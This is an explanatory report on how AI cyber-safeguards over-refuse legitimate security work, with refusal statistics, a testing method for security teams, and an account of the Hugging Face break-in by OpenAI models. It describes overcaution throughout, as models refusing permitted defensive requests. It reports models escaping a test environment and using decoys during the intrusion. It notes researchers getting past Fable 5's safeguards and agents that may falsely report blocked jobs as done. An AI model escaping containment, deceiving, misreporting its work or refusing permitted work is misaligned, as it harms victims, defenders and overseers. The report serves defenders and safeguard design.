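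The researchers treated all the explanations as safe and all the exploits as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify, because one may only crash a test program while another is nearly a finished attack. Three security experts therefore scored each one from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those needing less work to become an attack. The researchers treated scores of 1 and 2 as safe and scores of 3 and 4 as risky. This gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky 82.4% of the time.

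Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request: Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra, which had the lowest rate of the five, refused all 157 safe requests for a proof of concept but only five of the 430 safe requests to find and explain a flaw. Opus 5.5 had the highest rate because it refused the same 157 requests and, judging by its overall rate, nearly half of the requests for explanations.

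These are different problems for a defender. The hospital engineer could rely on GPT-6 Astra to look for flaws in her booking software, and she would know in advance that she had to prove them some other way. With Opus 5.5, she couldn't know in advance whether she would get even an explanation. A stricter standard than the one Saebo and colleagues use might require a public model to refuse every proof of concept. GPT-6 Astra's false positive rate would then be about 1%, while Opus 5.5's would still be near 50%.

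The other two closed models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, helped with some of the risky requests but were bad at telling them from the safe ones. Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the safe proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the risky ones. Of the three open-weight models, each given 1,290 requests, MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five and GLM-5.3 none.

Saebo and colleagues repeated part of the test on five models, adding a sentence of context at the start, for example that the user worked on a security team or was testing a client's systems. Three models barely changed. Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests, falling from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7% depending on the sentence, though the smallest fall is only about two requests. GPT-5.6 Terra's change was worse, because it refused fewer risky requests without giving more help with safe ones. The students' experience therefore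 seems to hold for at least one current model, and the added context made none of the five noticeably more helpful with safe requests.

The source of the refusals has changed since 2024. In this test, 99.5% of the closed models' refusals came from the provider's filters or an automatic switch to another model, rather than from the model itself. This should make false positives easier to fix for approved teams, because a developer can switch off their filters. But when a classifier acts first, the test can't show what the model itself would have done. Judging by OpenAI's August figures, GPT-5.6 Sol might have refused many of these requests anyway.

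Results also vary a lot between tests. *MobileCybench* (2026), which measures how well AI agents discover vulnerabilities, reports provider refusals in 25.0% of runs with Opus 4.8 and 42.4% with Opus 5, but in none of 91 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol refused every proof of concept in the test by Saebo and colleagues. The two tests used different tasks and different agent software, the program through which a model reads files and runs commands. Saebo and colleagues ran the model in OpenAI's Codex, while the *MobileCybench* runs used OpenCode. Either difference could explain the gap. A security team therefore can't assume that a refusal rate from somebody else's test applies to its own work.

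Both tests are about finding and proving flaws. They provide little evidence about the work that follows a break-in, but the best-known case of safeguards hindering a defender involved that work.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The responders had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done and in what order, which passwords and keys it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys.

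According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent this material, including large amounts of the intruder's real commands and code, to leading models through their developers' commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It finished the analysis in hours, and it says such work would usually take days. Because the model ran on the team's own machines, none of the intruder's data or the exposed passwords and keys left the company.

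Log analysis was the only task in the student study with no refusals. Hugging Face was also analysing logs, but its logs were full of an attacker's commands. A safeguard that screens text will react to those commands, whatever the defender calls the task.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software, with reduced refusals and without the classifiers it uses in its products. During the testing, the models got out of the test environment. Hugging Face didn't know this when it wrote its account, but it had guessed correctly that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy".

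The company advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, but wrote that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI later supported that view when it concluded, in its technical report on the incident, that its production safeguards would have detected the models' behaviour as unsafe. Safeguards might therefore have stopped this attack early, although they also hampered the people cleaning up after it.

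### The "safety penalty"

In *The safety penalty*, published in August, David Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, uses the title phrase for the friction that arises when safeguards designed for the general public obstruct legitimate security work. Every refusal forces an analyst to do the job by hand, and during an attack she can't recover the lost time. He argues that attackers avoid this friction because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Defenders used to accept it because hosted models were so much better. Now that open-weight models have nearly caught up in reasoning, he thinks defenders often put up with restrictions and get no advantage in return.

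Hugging Face is his main example, and he writes that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed its response. Hugging Face mentions no delay in its own account. Trying the hosted models and setting up another must have taken some time, but nobody has published how much. OpenAI says Hugging Face had already stopped the activity, and begun containing the damage and reconstructing events with its own open models, by the time the two companies made contact. The case therefore shows that safeguards blocked responders during a real incident, but not that the blocking made the damage worse.

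Bianco is right that most organisations would have coped less well. Hugging Face works with open-weight models every day and has the machines to run them. A hospital whose only AI tool is a hosted model would have had no alternative.

His broader claim about lost advantage fits the figures from Saebo and colleagues fairly well. When Opus 5.5 agreed to a safe request, it succeeded 78.1% of the time. But when refusals are counted as failures, all three open-weight models did better than any closed one, succeeding on 62% to 68% of the safe requests whose results the researchers could check. Opus 5.5 was less useful overall because it refused so often. This comparison covers only the public versions, so it doesn't show what an approved defender would get from the same models. Bianco's claim that attackers lose nothing is also a little too strong, because they must either give up the most capable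 models, which are hosted, or face the same classifiers as everyone else.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that a team responding to an incident can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or its account get flagged. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that his business is built on open models and that he has long opposed restricting them. She also quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Sacks's claim goes well beyond the evidence, since the same tasks would be just as easy for an attacker.

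The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, reports that Fable 5 would not proofread his article about the incident and moved him to a less capable model. He suspects that restrictions meant to make people safer may be having the opposite effect. He also finds it infuriating that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's models against an attack by OpenAI's models, though his claim that it couldn't is partly a guess, because Hugging Face never named the models that refused its requests.

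The developers don't deny that false positives happen, but say defenders should apply for approved access. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme within days and encouraged other defenders to apply. This is reasonable for a team that applies in good time, but it doesn't help one that discovers the problem during an attack. Few victims can expect to be admitted as quickly as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own models had broken into.

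### How a security team can measure its own false positives

Published rates transfer badly, so a team that depends on a hosted model needs its own figures. It can get them in a few days with material it already has.

1. **Collect real tasks.** The team picks about 20 past examples of each kind of work it does, such as reading logs, examining malware, hardening machines and checking its own code. It removes passwords and personal data but leaves the attacker's material in, because that is what blocked Hugging Face. It should tell the provider beforehand, since a sudden batch of malware could get an account flagged.
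2. **Add ordinary coding tasks.** These show whether a model is bad at security work because of its safeguards or simply bad at the job.
3. **Use the normal setup.** The team runs every task through the software and account that it would use in an emergency, and does so more than once.
4. **Vary the context.** It runs some of the tasks both with and without a truthful sentence about who is asking and why. If the sentence makes refusals more common, the team can leave it out.
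5. **Have a person read the results.** Somebody records what happened to each task and how long it took.

An experiment on open-weight models shows why the ordinary coding tasks matter. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) compared standard models with versions that other developers had modified to remove most of the tendency to refuse. The standard Gemma 4 31B completed 0.7% of the security tasks, and the modified version completed 14.0%. Neither version refused anything, so refusals don't explain the gap. The modified version was also better at ordinary coding, so at least part of the gap was unrelated to security.

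A person should read the answers because software that looks for set phrases can overcount or undercount refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares phrase matching with the verdicts of two AI judges on a large collection of prompts. For GPT-5 mini, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often apologised and then answered. For Opus 5, it gave 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%, because the model declined in a conversational tone. A team with too many answers to read could use AI judges and check a sample by hand.

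For each task, the reader needs to separate these outcomes:

| What happened | What it tells the team |
|---|---|
| The provider's filter stopped the request | Approved access might fix it |
| Another, weaker model answered | A filter was triggered, even if the answer was usable |
| The model declined in its own words, or stayed vague | Removing the filter alone won't help |
| The model tried and failed | The safeguards are probably not to blame |
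| The model completed the task | The setup works for this kind of task |

When a weaker model answers the questions another model refused, a team that looks only at the final answers can easily miss the refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56% when the testers counted those refusals as failures.

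The timing of a refusal also matters, because a late one can waste much of an hour of an analyst's time and leave half-finished work to sort out, while an early one takes only a few seconds. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra nearly always refused at once. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, before a filter stopped it.

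The team should work out a refusal rate for each kind of task. If the test includes hundreds of routine questions, an overall average would hide a serious problem with malware tasks. With 20 examples, the rates will be rough. If the model refuses 3 of 20 malware tasks, the measured rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. That is still enough to distinguish occasional refusals from refusals so frequent that the team can't rely on the model.

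Even a low block rate can disrupt a long investigation. If a filter blocks 5% of requests at random, an investigation that needs 20 requests has a 64% chance of meeting at least one block (1 − 0.95²⁰). A person can rephrase the request or do that step herself, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent working alone may fail silently and report the job as done. Anyone who uses such an agent should set it to raise an alert whenever a request is refused.

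The team also needs a fallback for tasks with high refusal rates. One option is approved access to a hosted model, provided the team gets it in advance and repeats the test on the new account. An open-weight model on the team's own machines is less likely to refuse, and it keeps working if a hosted provider suspends the team's account. It has to pass the same tests, because its answers can still be wrong. A hospital that can't afford suitable machines could arrange for a supplier or an incident response firm to run the model, and agree in advance what data the hospital may send.

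The team should practise switching to the fallback model, starting with it turned off, and time how long it takes to get the first useful answer. It should also decide who may order the switch and after how many refusals, so that staff don't spend the first hour of an attack rewording prompts. The team should repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model or its filters. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 26,500 tokens before a refusal, but its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged only 262, so a task that used to be mostly finished before a refusal may now stop at the first step.

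## Deciding which security requests to allow, restrict or prohibit

Developers block some legitimate requests on purpose. If Fable 5 refuses a penetration tester who has her client's permission, the refusal is a false positive from her point of view, but the classifier has worked as Anthropic designed it. Anthropic counts only unintended blocks as false positives, so readers need a list of what it intends to block to interpret its claims about them. Anthropic published such a list for Fable 5 after restoring access to the model in July.

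### Four categories of security work

The list runs from the most clearly dangerous work to the most clearly harmless:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware and other malware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from security software, sending stolen data out of a network | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining extra permissions inside a network, finding flaws that other public models would miss | Block it until Anthropic can limit it to people it knows to be legitimate |
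| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, installing patches, reading logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it; any block is probably a mistake |

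Anthropic prohibits the work in the top row because it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of this work. For example, a red team may try to evade a hospital's security software to find out whether anyone would notice. Anthropic still blocks this because the potential harm is high and real attackers do it often.

Security professionals do high-risk work every day, and it resembles an attack by design. According to Anthropic, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one only in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have, and a classifier can't check either. Anthropic therefore blocks this category mainly because it lacks information about the user, and vetting users could make the most difference here.

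Low-risk work, such as scanning a company's public systems, is mostly defensive, though an attacker might also start with such a scan. Benign work improves security and has almost no potential for abuse.

Some closely related tasks fall into different categories, such as studying malware, which is benign, and debugging it, which is prohibited. An analyst who has to get a broken sample running before she can study it is doing both, and a conservative classifier could easily misclassify her request.

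The categories are also stricter than Anthropic's rules for its customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows legal security research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. A penetration tester with a signed contract can therefore follow every rule and still be blocked repeatedly. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

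### Whether another public model could find the same flaw

Finding vulnerabilities falls into two of the four categories. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find a flaw if many widely available models could also find it, but not if only top experts or a Mythos-class model could. This is sensible because if attackers can already find a flaw with another model, blocking Fable barely slows them down but stops defenders from using it to find and fix the flaw.

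In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic applied much the same test to flaws that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify despite its safeguards. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, so Anthropic concluded that the researchers had not accessed any ability unique to Mythos-class models.

The boundary moves because other models and tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component. Just before the flaw became public in December 2021, a model that could find it would have given an attacker something no other tool could, so a request to find it would have been high risk. The same request is low risk today because every scanner detects the flaw, so the model gives an attacker nothing new.

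Which requests need restricting also changes as people patch software. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter article, argues that releasing Mythos without safeguards would have been much less dangerous by the time of Fable 5 than in February, and less dangerous still within months, because the software world adapts. This is probably true of browsers, which update themselves, but less true of hospital equipment that nobody has patched since February.

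The test works well for a flaw that somebody has already found, because Anthropic can check whether other models find it too. It is much harder to apply to a new request. An engineer who asks for flaws in her booking software doesn't know how well hidden they are, and a classifier that has to act before the model has found any lacks that information too.

That may be one reason Anthropic now uses a simpler rule. Opus 5, released on 24 July according to the security vendor MindFort, lets any user search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Fable 5.1 has done the same since 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the form in which computers run software. Anthropic considers those searches more typical of attackers, who often lack the source code. A classifier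 can usually detect which form a user has supplied, but not how hard a flaw is to find.

Test results in the system card suggest that letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code added little to what they could already do. In one test, models had to find a flaw in open-source software and then build as much of an exploit as they could. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, found a flaw in 78.7% of attempts, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which was already public. The models differed much more at exploiting the flaws, with Mythos 5.1 getting the top exploit score on 17 targets and Opus 5 on 4. In a separate test on flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5.1 built a full working exploit in 98.0% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Anthropic's own results therefore support letting the public find flaws with Fable 5.1 while continuing to block exploits.

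This reasoning is somewhat circular, since Opus 5 was widely available only because Anthropic had released it five weeks earlier. A developer that compares each new model with its own previous one can justify to itself loosening restrictions a little each time. In this case the outcome would probably have been similar anyway, because anyone could by then download GLM-5.3, which was very good at finding flaws.

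The new rule also hinders some defenders. A hospital that buys a scanner or an infusion pump usually gets only the compiled software, so its engineer can't use Fable 5.1 to check it for vulnerabilities. Yet a thief can use Fable 5.1 to search a clinic's booking program for them, because that program's source code is public.

### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes near any boundary. To miss fewer harmful requests, Anthropic sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that this blocks, and it covers much of the low-risk category and a little of the benign one.

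Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but did it so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers will often reach only material inside the margin, which is unlikely to do harm. After the Amazon report, Anthropic added a classifier that flagged still more routine coding and debugging.

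Fable 5.1 screens traffic in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity as it processes text, checks all traffic and passes on anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines that traffic. The results from both stages determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks written by automated red teams. Anthropic gave the most weight to long tasks that the model carries out by itself, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

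The safety margin in cyber safeguards also affects ordinary programmers. The developer paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two are the same model, and Fable lost the points because cyber safeguards acted on tasks that had nothing to do with security.

### Falling back to a weaker model

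Opus 4.8 answers most of the cyber requests that Fable's classifiers block, which for many tasks is much better than a refusal. If a classifier mistakenly blocks an engineer's request for help reading a log, Opus 4.8 can probably help her instead, and she loses little because both models are good.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 helps less when an engineer needs to prove that a flaw is real. Opus 4.8 refused nearly all of Saebo and colleagues' safe requests for a proof of concept, so an engineer whose request Fable refuses will often get a second refusal.

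An attacker also ends up with Opus 4.8, which is easier to misuse. SC Media reports that in a test by Anthropic, an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, mostly on simple tasks. Anthropic can tolerate this because Opus 4.8 was already public, so the attacker gains nothing new by reaching it through Fable.

Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* recommends sending explicit security work straight to Opus 4.8, so that the model doesn't change in the middle of a task. This was good advice in June, but it is now too broad because later versions of Fable allow searches for flaws in source code. It still makes sense for work that a team knows Fable will block.

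Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. This figure counts a session once even if it had ten blocks. It also includes sessions where the classifiers were right to stop an attacker, and blocks for biology, chemistry and distillation. It is therefore not a false-positive rate, which would be the share of legitimate requests that the classifiers blocked.

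The rate for security teams could have been far higher than the overall rate. Suppose that 4% of all sessions involved a fallback and that three-quarters of those were security sessions. The share of security sessions with a fallback would then be 60% if security work made up 5% of all sessions, but only 10% if it made up 30%. Anthropic's figure is compatible with both.

### What changed in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

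Besides opening up source code, Anthropic reduced the number of unintended blocks in Fable 5.1. The classifiers now trigger less often on secure coding, patching known flaws, incident response and defensive configuration. Anthropic also widened the safety margin because the model had become more capable. The two changes are compatible because a classifier that recognises plainly defensive work more accurately can block less of it while being stricter about doubtful cases.

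To measure the improvement, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to select the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. The comparison is useful because Anthropic tested all the classifiers on the same sessions. However, selecting only purely defensive sessions may have left out the ambiguous ones that cause security teams the most trouble.

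Fable 5.2 brought a larger reduction in blocks in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures from early testing: about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 overall, 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. If nearly all the blocks were in those two subjects, cybersecurity accounted for roughly three-quarters of them under Fable 5.1. The classifiers still block penetration testing and exploit writing.

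Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks it removed were probably false positives. A team that ran into ten blocks a week with Fable 5.1 might now expect about four, though the number will vary widely by kind of work. The figures don't measure what share of legitimate security requests Fable 5.2 still blocks.

### How OpenAI's approach compares

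OpenAI seems to restrict the public in much the same way as Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra explained nearly all the flaws that Saebo and colleagues gave it but refused every request for a proof of concept, as one would expect if OpenAI let anyone find flaws but not exploit them. OpenAI's written rules for approved users also resemble Anthropic's usage policy, since both depend on authorisation. Google must restrict some public requests too, because it offers vetted defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails.

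OpenAI builds much of its restriction on security requests into the model, so removing GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers made little difference to the advanced requests it completed. Anthropic relies far more on classifiers. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without them through its developer interface, the model refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Those requests covered 16 policy areas, so the result is only indirect evidence about security work, but Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 kept helping with dual-use security tasks.

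Anthropic can therefore exempt a team or correct a bad boundary without retraining the model, but anyone who gets past the classifiers will find the model fairly helpful. Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A developer that follows OpenAI's approach has a second barrier in the model itself, but has to train and maintain another model for defenders.

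### Benign work that classifiers still block

Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and the study of malware as benign, but users' reports from June don't match that list. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 sent his routine incident response, detection and forensic work to Opus 4.8. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be reacting to the topic of cybersecurity rather than separating harmless from malicious work. A French article, *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, describes similar complaints about simple code analysis and attributes the blocks to keywords.

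The keyword explanation is probably wrong, at least for later versions, because both stages of Fable 5.1's screening process much more than individual words. CSO's suggestion is more plausible and fits what happened to Hugging Face's responders. A probe classifies an intrusion log as cybersecurity content, and the classifier behind it may then classify the log as an attack.

These are early impressions from a few people, and Anthropic has since changed the classifiers several times. More recently, Opus 5.5 refused nearly half of the requests from Saebo and colleagues to find and explain a flaw in code. If Anthropic applies the same rule to Opus 5.5 as to Opus 5, it meant to allow those requests. A team should therefore use the published categories to decide which blocks to report, and its own tests to find out what works.

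### What a stricter classifier costs

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly innocent people when attackers are rare. Suppose users of a hypothetical product send 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. One classifier setting catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others. A stricter setting catches 99.9% and wrongly blocks 10%.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
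|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 99 | 99.9 |
| Malicious requests let through | 1 | 0.1 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 4,995 | 9,990 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The stricter setting stops about one more malicious request but blocks 4,995 more legitimate ones. It also makes long jobs much harder to finish. If blocks occur at random, the chance that a 20-request investigation is blocked at least once rises from 64% to 88%.

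The stricter setting can still be worthwhile if the harm is severe enough. For each extra malicious request it stops, it wrongly blocks another 5,550 legitimate ones (4,995 ÷ 0.9). If each wrong block wastes five minutes, that is about 460 hours of work, or $46,000 at $100 an hour. If one in a thousand of the malicious requests that get through leads to an attack costing $50 million, each does $50,000 of damage on average, slightly more than the cost of stopping it. If the attack would cost $1 billion, the stricter setting is easily worth it.

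Both sides of this calculation are uncertain. Wrongly blocking a request can do far more harm than wasting five minutes if an intruder is still in the hospital's network. The estimate of damage should include only what the attacker couldn't have done with another model, such as an open-weight one, so it depends heavily on whether other public models can find the same flaw or build the same exploit. A strict setting makes most sense for abilities that are both very dangerous and hard to get elsewhere.

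The example also treats requests as independent, which makes the classifier look better than it is. An attacker who finds one wording that works can reuse it, so the malicious requests that get through may all belong to the same attack.

### Judging users as well as requests

A developer who knows something about the user can get much better results from the same classifier. Suppose that approved defenders send 50,000 requests and only one is malicious, perhaps because somebody has stolen an account. The looser setting would block about 2,500 legitimate requests to stop that one. If a group of suspicious new accounts sent 1,000 requests, 100 of them malicious, the classifier would correctly block 99 and wrongly block 45, so about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct. It makes sense to relax the blocks for the approved defenders and keep them for the suspicious accounts.

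Counting a user's blocked requests is a poor way to tell defenders from attackers. Safeguards wrongly block some users more often than others, and a professional malware researcher may be blocked more often than a careful attacker. A developer that suspended everyone with many blocked requests would lose a lot of defenders.

Reviewing whole conversations provides more context. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it answers. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. With Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

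Attackers are rare, which causes the same difficulty here. If each request in the illustrative example were a separate conversation, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 999 false alarms alongside roughly 78 correct ones. But a false alarm at this stage takes a reviewer a few minutes and doesn't interrupt the user, so a developer can tolerate many more of them than if each one blocked an answer. Because the review comes after the model has replied, it can't take back a working exploit, though it can help catch an attacker who needs many conversations.

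## Setting access tiers and what each one permits

A developer that decides to relax its safeguards for defenders has to choose how many levels of access to offer and what to allow at each. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, changes both which models a customer can use and how often those models refuse, while Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives every member the same models and changes only the safeguards. Google also runs a scheme, the Fairwind Program.

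### The two programmes side by side

The table follows OpenAI's guide for applicants and a help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Level | Main permitted work | Models | Who may apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI standard | Secure coding, code review, patching | Public models with standard safeguards | No application needed | Not applicable | Not applicable |
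| Daybreak Blue | Sorting vulnerability reports, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Adults and organisations | Not stated | Not stated |
| Daybreak Red | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research | Fewer refusals on newer general models too, including GPT-6.2; also GPT-5.6-Cyber | Organisations | Not stated | Not stated |
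| GPT-6 Cyber | As for Red | GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations, with separate approval | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and validating vulnerabilities | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Penetration testing, imitating known attackers, writing offensive tools and exploits | The same | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
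| Anthropic Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | The same | Organisations | 25 | None |

OpenAI introduced Blue and Red in August, when many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both expect most defenders to need only the entry level. OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Blue, and Anthropic considers Defense Access enough for most operators of critical infrastructure.

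Individuals can apply only for the entry level in either programme. OpenAI seems to have tightened this rule, because it wrote in August that both Blue and Red were available to approved individuals, and its guide now reserves Red for organisations. A few individuals may have Red as an exception, but nobody can apply for one.

Approved access often has to be switched on before it takes effect. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so an administrator has to enable it for particular people or projects. A user of the Codex app then has to turn it on before making a request. Anthropic activates access automatically on its smaller plans, but an administrator has to assign it on Enterprise and API accounts. A team that repeats its refusal tests on a newly approved account should first check that access is on, because otherwise the tests will measure the public safeguards again.

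Anthropic doesn't explain its limits of 75 and 25 users. They may be meant to reduce the number of accounts a thief could steal. Suppose each account has a 0.5% chance of being stolen each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is stolen in a year is then 12% with 25 users, 31% with 75 and 39% with 100 (1 − 0.995ⁿ for n users). On these invented figures, limiting a large firm to 75 users reduces the risk only a little, but the limit of 25 reduces it substantially for the most dangerous tier.

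### What stays prohibited

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which stop a system from serving its users), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and anything the user says is malicious. The list for Fable 5 also prohibited writing malware and hiding from security software. Red Team Access covers offensive tools and imitating real attackers, so it probably allows some work that Anthropic blocks completely for the public.

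OpenAI's rule depends more on the owner's permission than Anthropic's does. The difference could matter to a hospital that wants to test whether its booking site would survive a flood of traffic. Anthropic's list makes no exception for a denial-of-service test that the owner has agreed to. OpenAI's wording seems to allow one, though its models might still refuse to help. Anthropic's rule is easier to enforce because a classifier doesn't have to determine whether the owner has agreed.

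Anthropic warns that its safeguards may mistakenly block approved users from doing permitted work in any tier, and OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place even for Red.

### Relaxing a general model or training a specialised one

A tier can reduce refusals on a general-purpose model or give access to a specialised one. For the Blue tier, OpenAI only had to remove the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol. That model still refused nearly all of the most advanced requests, so OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for the Red tier.

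Specialised models can also refuse many requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of a set of advanced requests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber later completed 95.0% of the same set. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

Specialised training made GPT-5.6-Cyber better at some tasks but not all. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. On the harder ExploitBench, where more of the target's defences stay on and the model gets less information, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best within the standard limit of 300 steps. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 steps. A team that has both models should try both on its own work.

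GPT-6 Cyber has a clearer lead over its general counterpart, GPT-6 Astra. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it outperforms Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so the lead isn't only due to fewer refusals. GPT-6 Cyber also scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Some of that improvement must come from the newer general model it is built on.

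Training a separate model also lets a developer teach it restraint. Eric Wallace, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI wanted the model to follow instructions about which systems it may access. A permissive agent that goes outside the agreed systems can do damage even when its user is honest, so Red customers need this restraint more than most.

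The drawback is delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber about two months after Astra, the model it is based on. OpenAI has since updated its general models to GPT-6.2, but Daybreak has no specialised version of those yet. GPT-6 Cyber is so far available only to some Red customers, though Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI plans to extend it to all of them.

Anthropic avoids most of this delay because it can adjust its classifiers for each tier. It made Mythos 5.2 available in all three tiers and intends to add future models. It is hard to tell which approach gives defenders the better tool. Anthropic lists a CyScenarioBench score of 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, well below Mythos 5.2's, but the two companies' models were tested on different tasks, so the scores aren't comparable.

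### Why Daybreak Blue unlocks less on newer models

When OpenAI introduced Blue, it reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's best public general model. Blue no longer does this for the newest models:

| General models | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier supported models | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
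| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |

For the middle group, an employee with only Blue access benefits from her employer's Red approval. For GPT-6.2 she needs Red herself.

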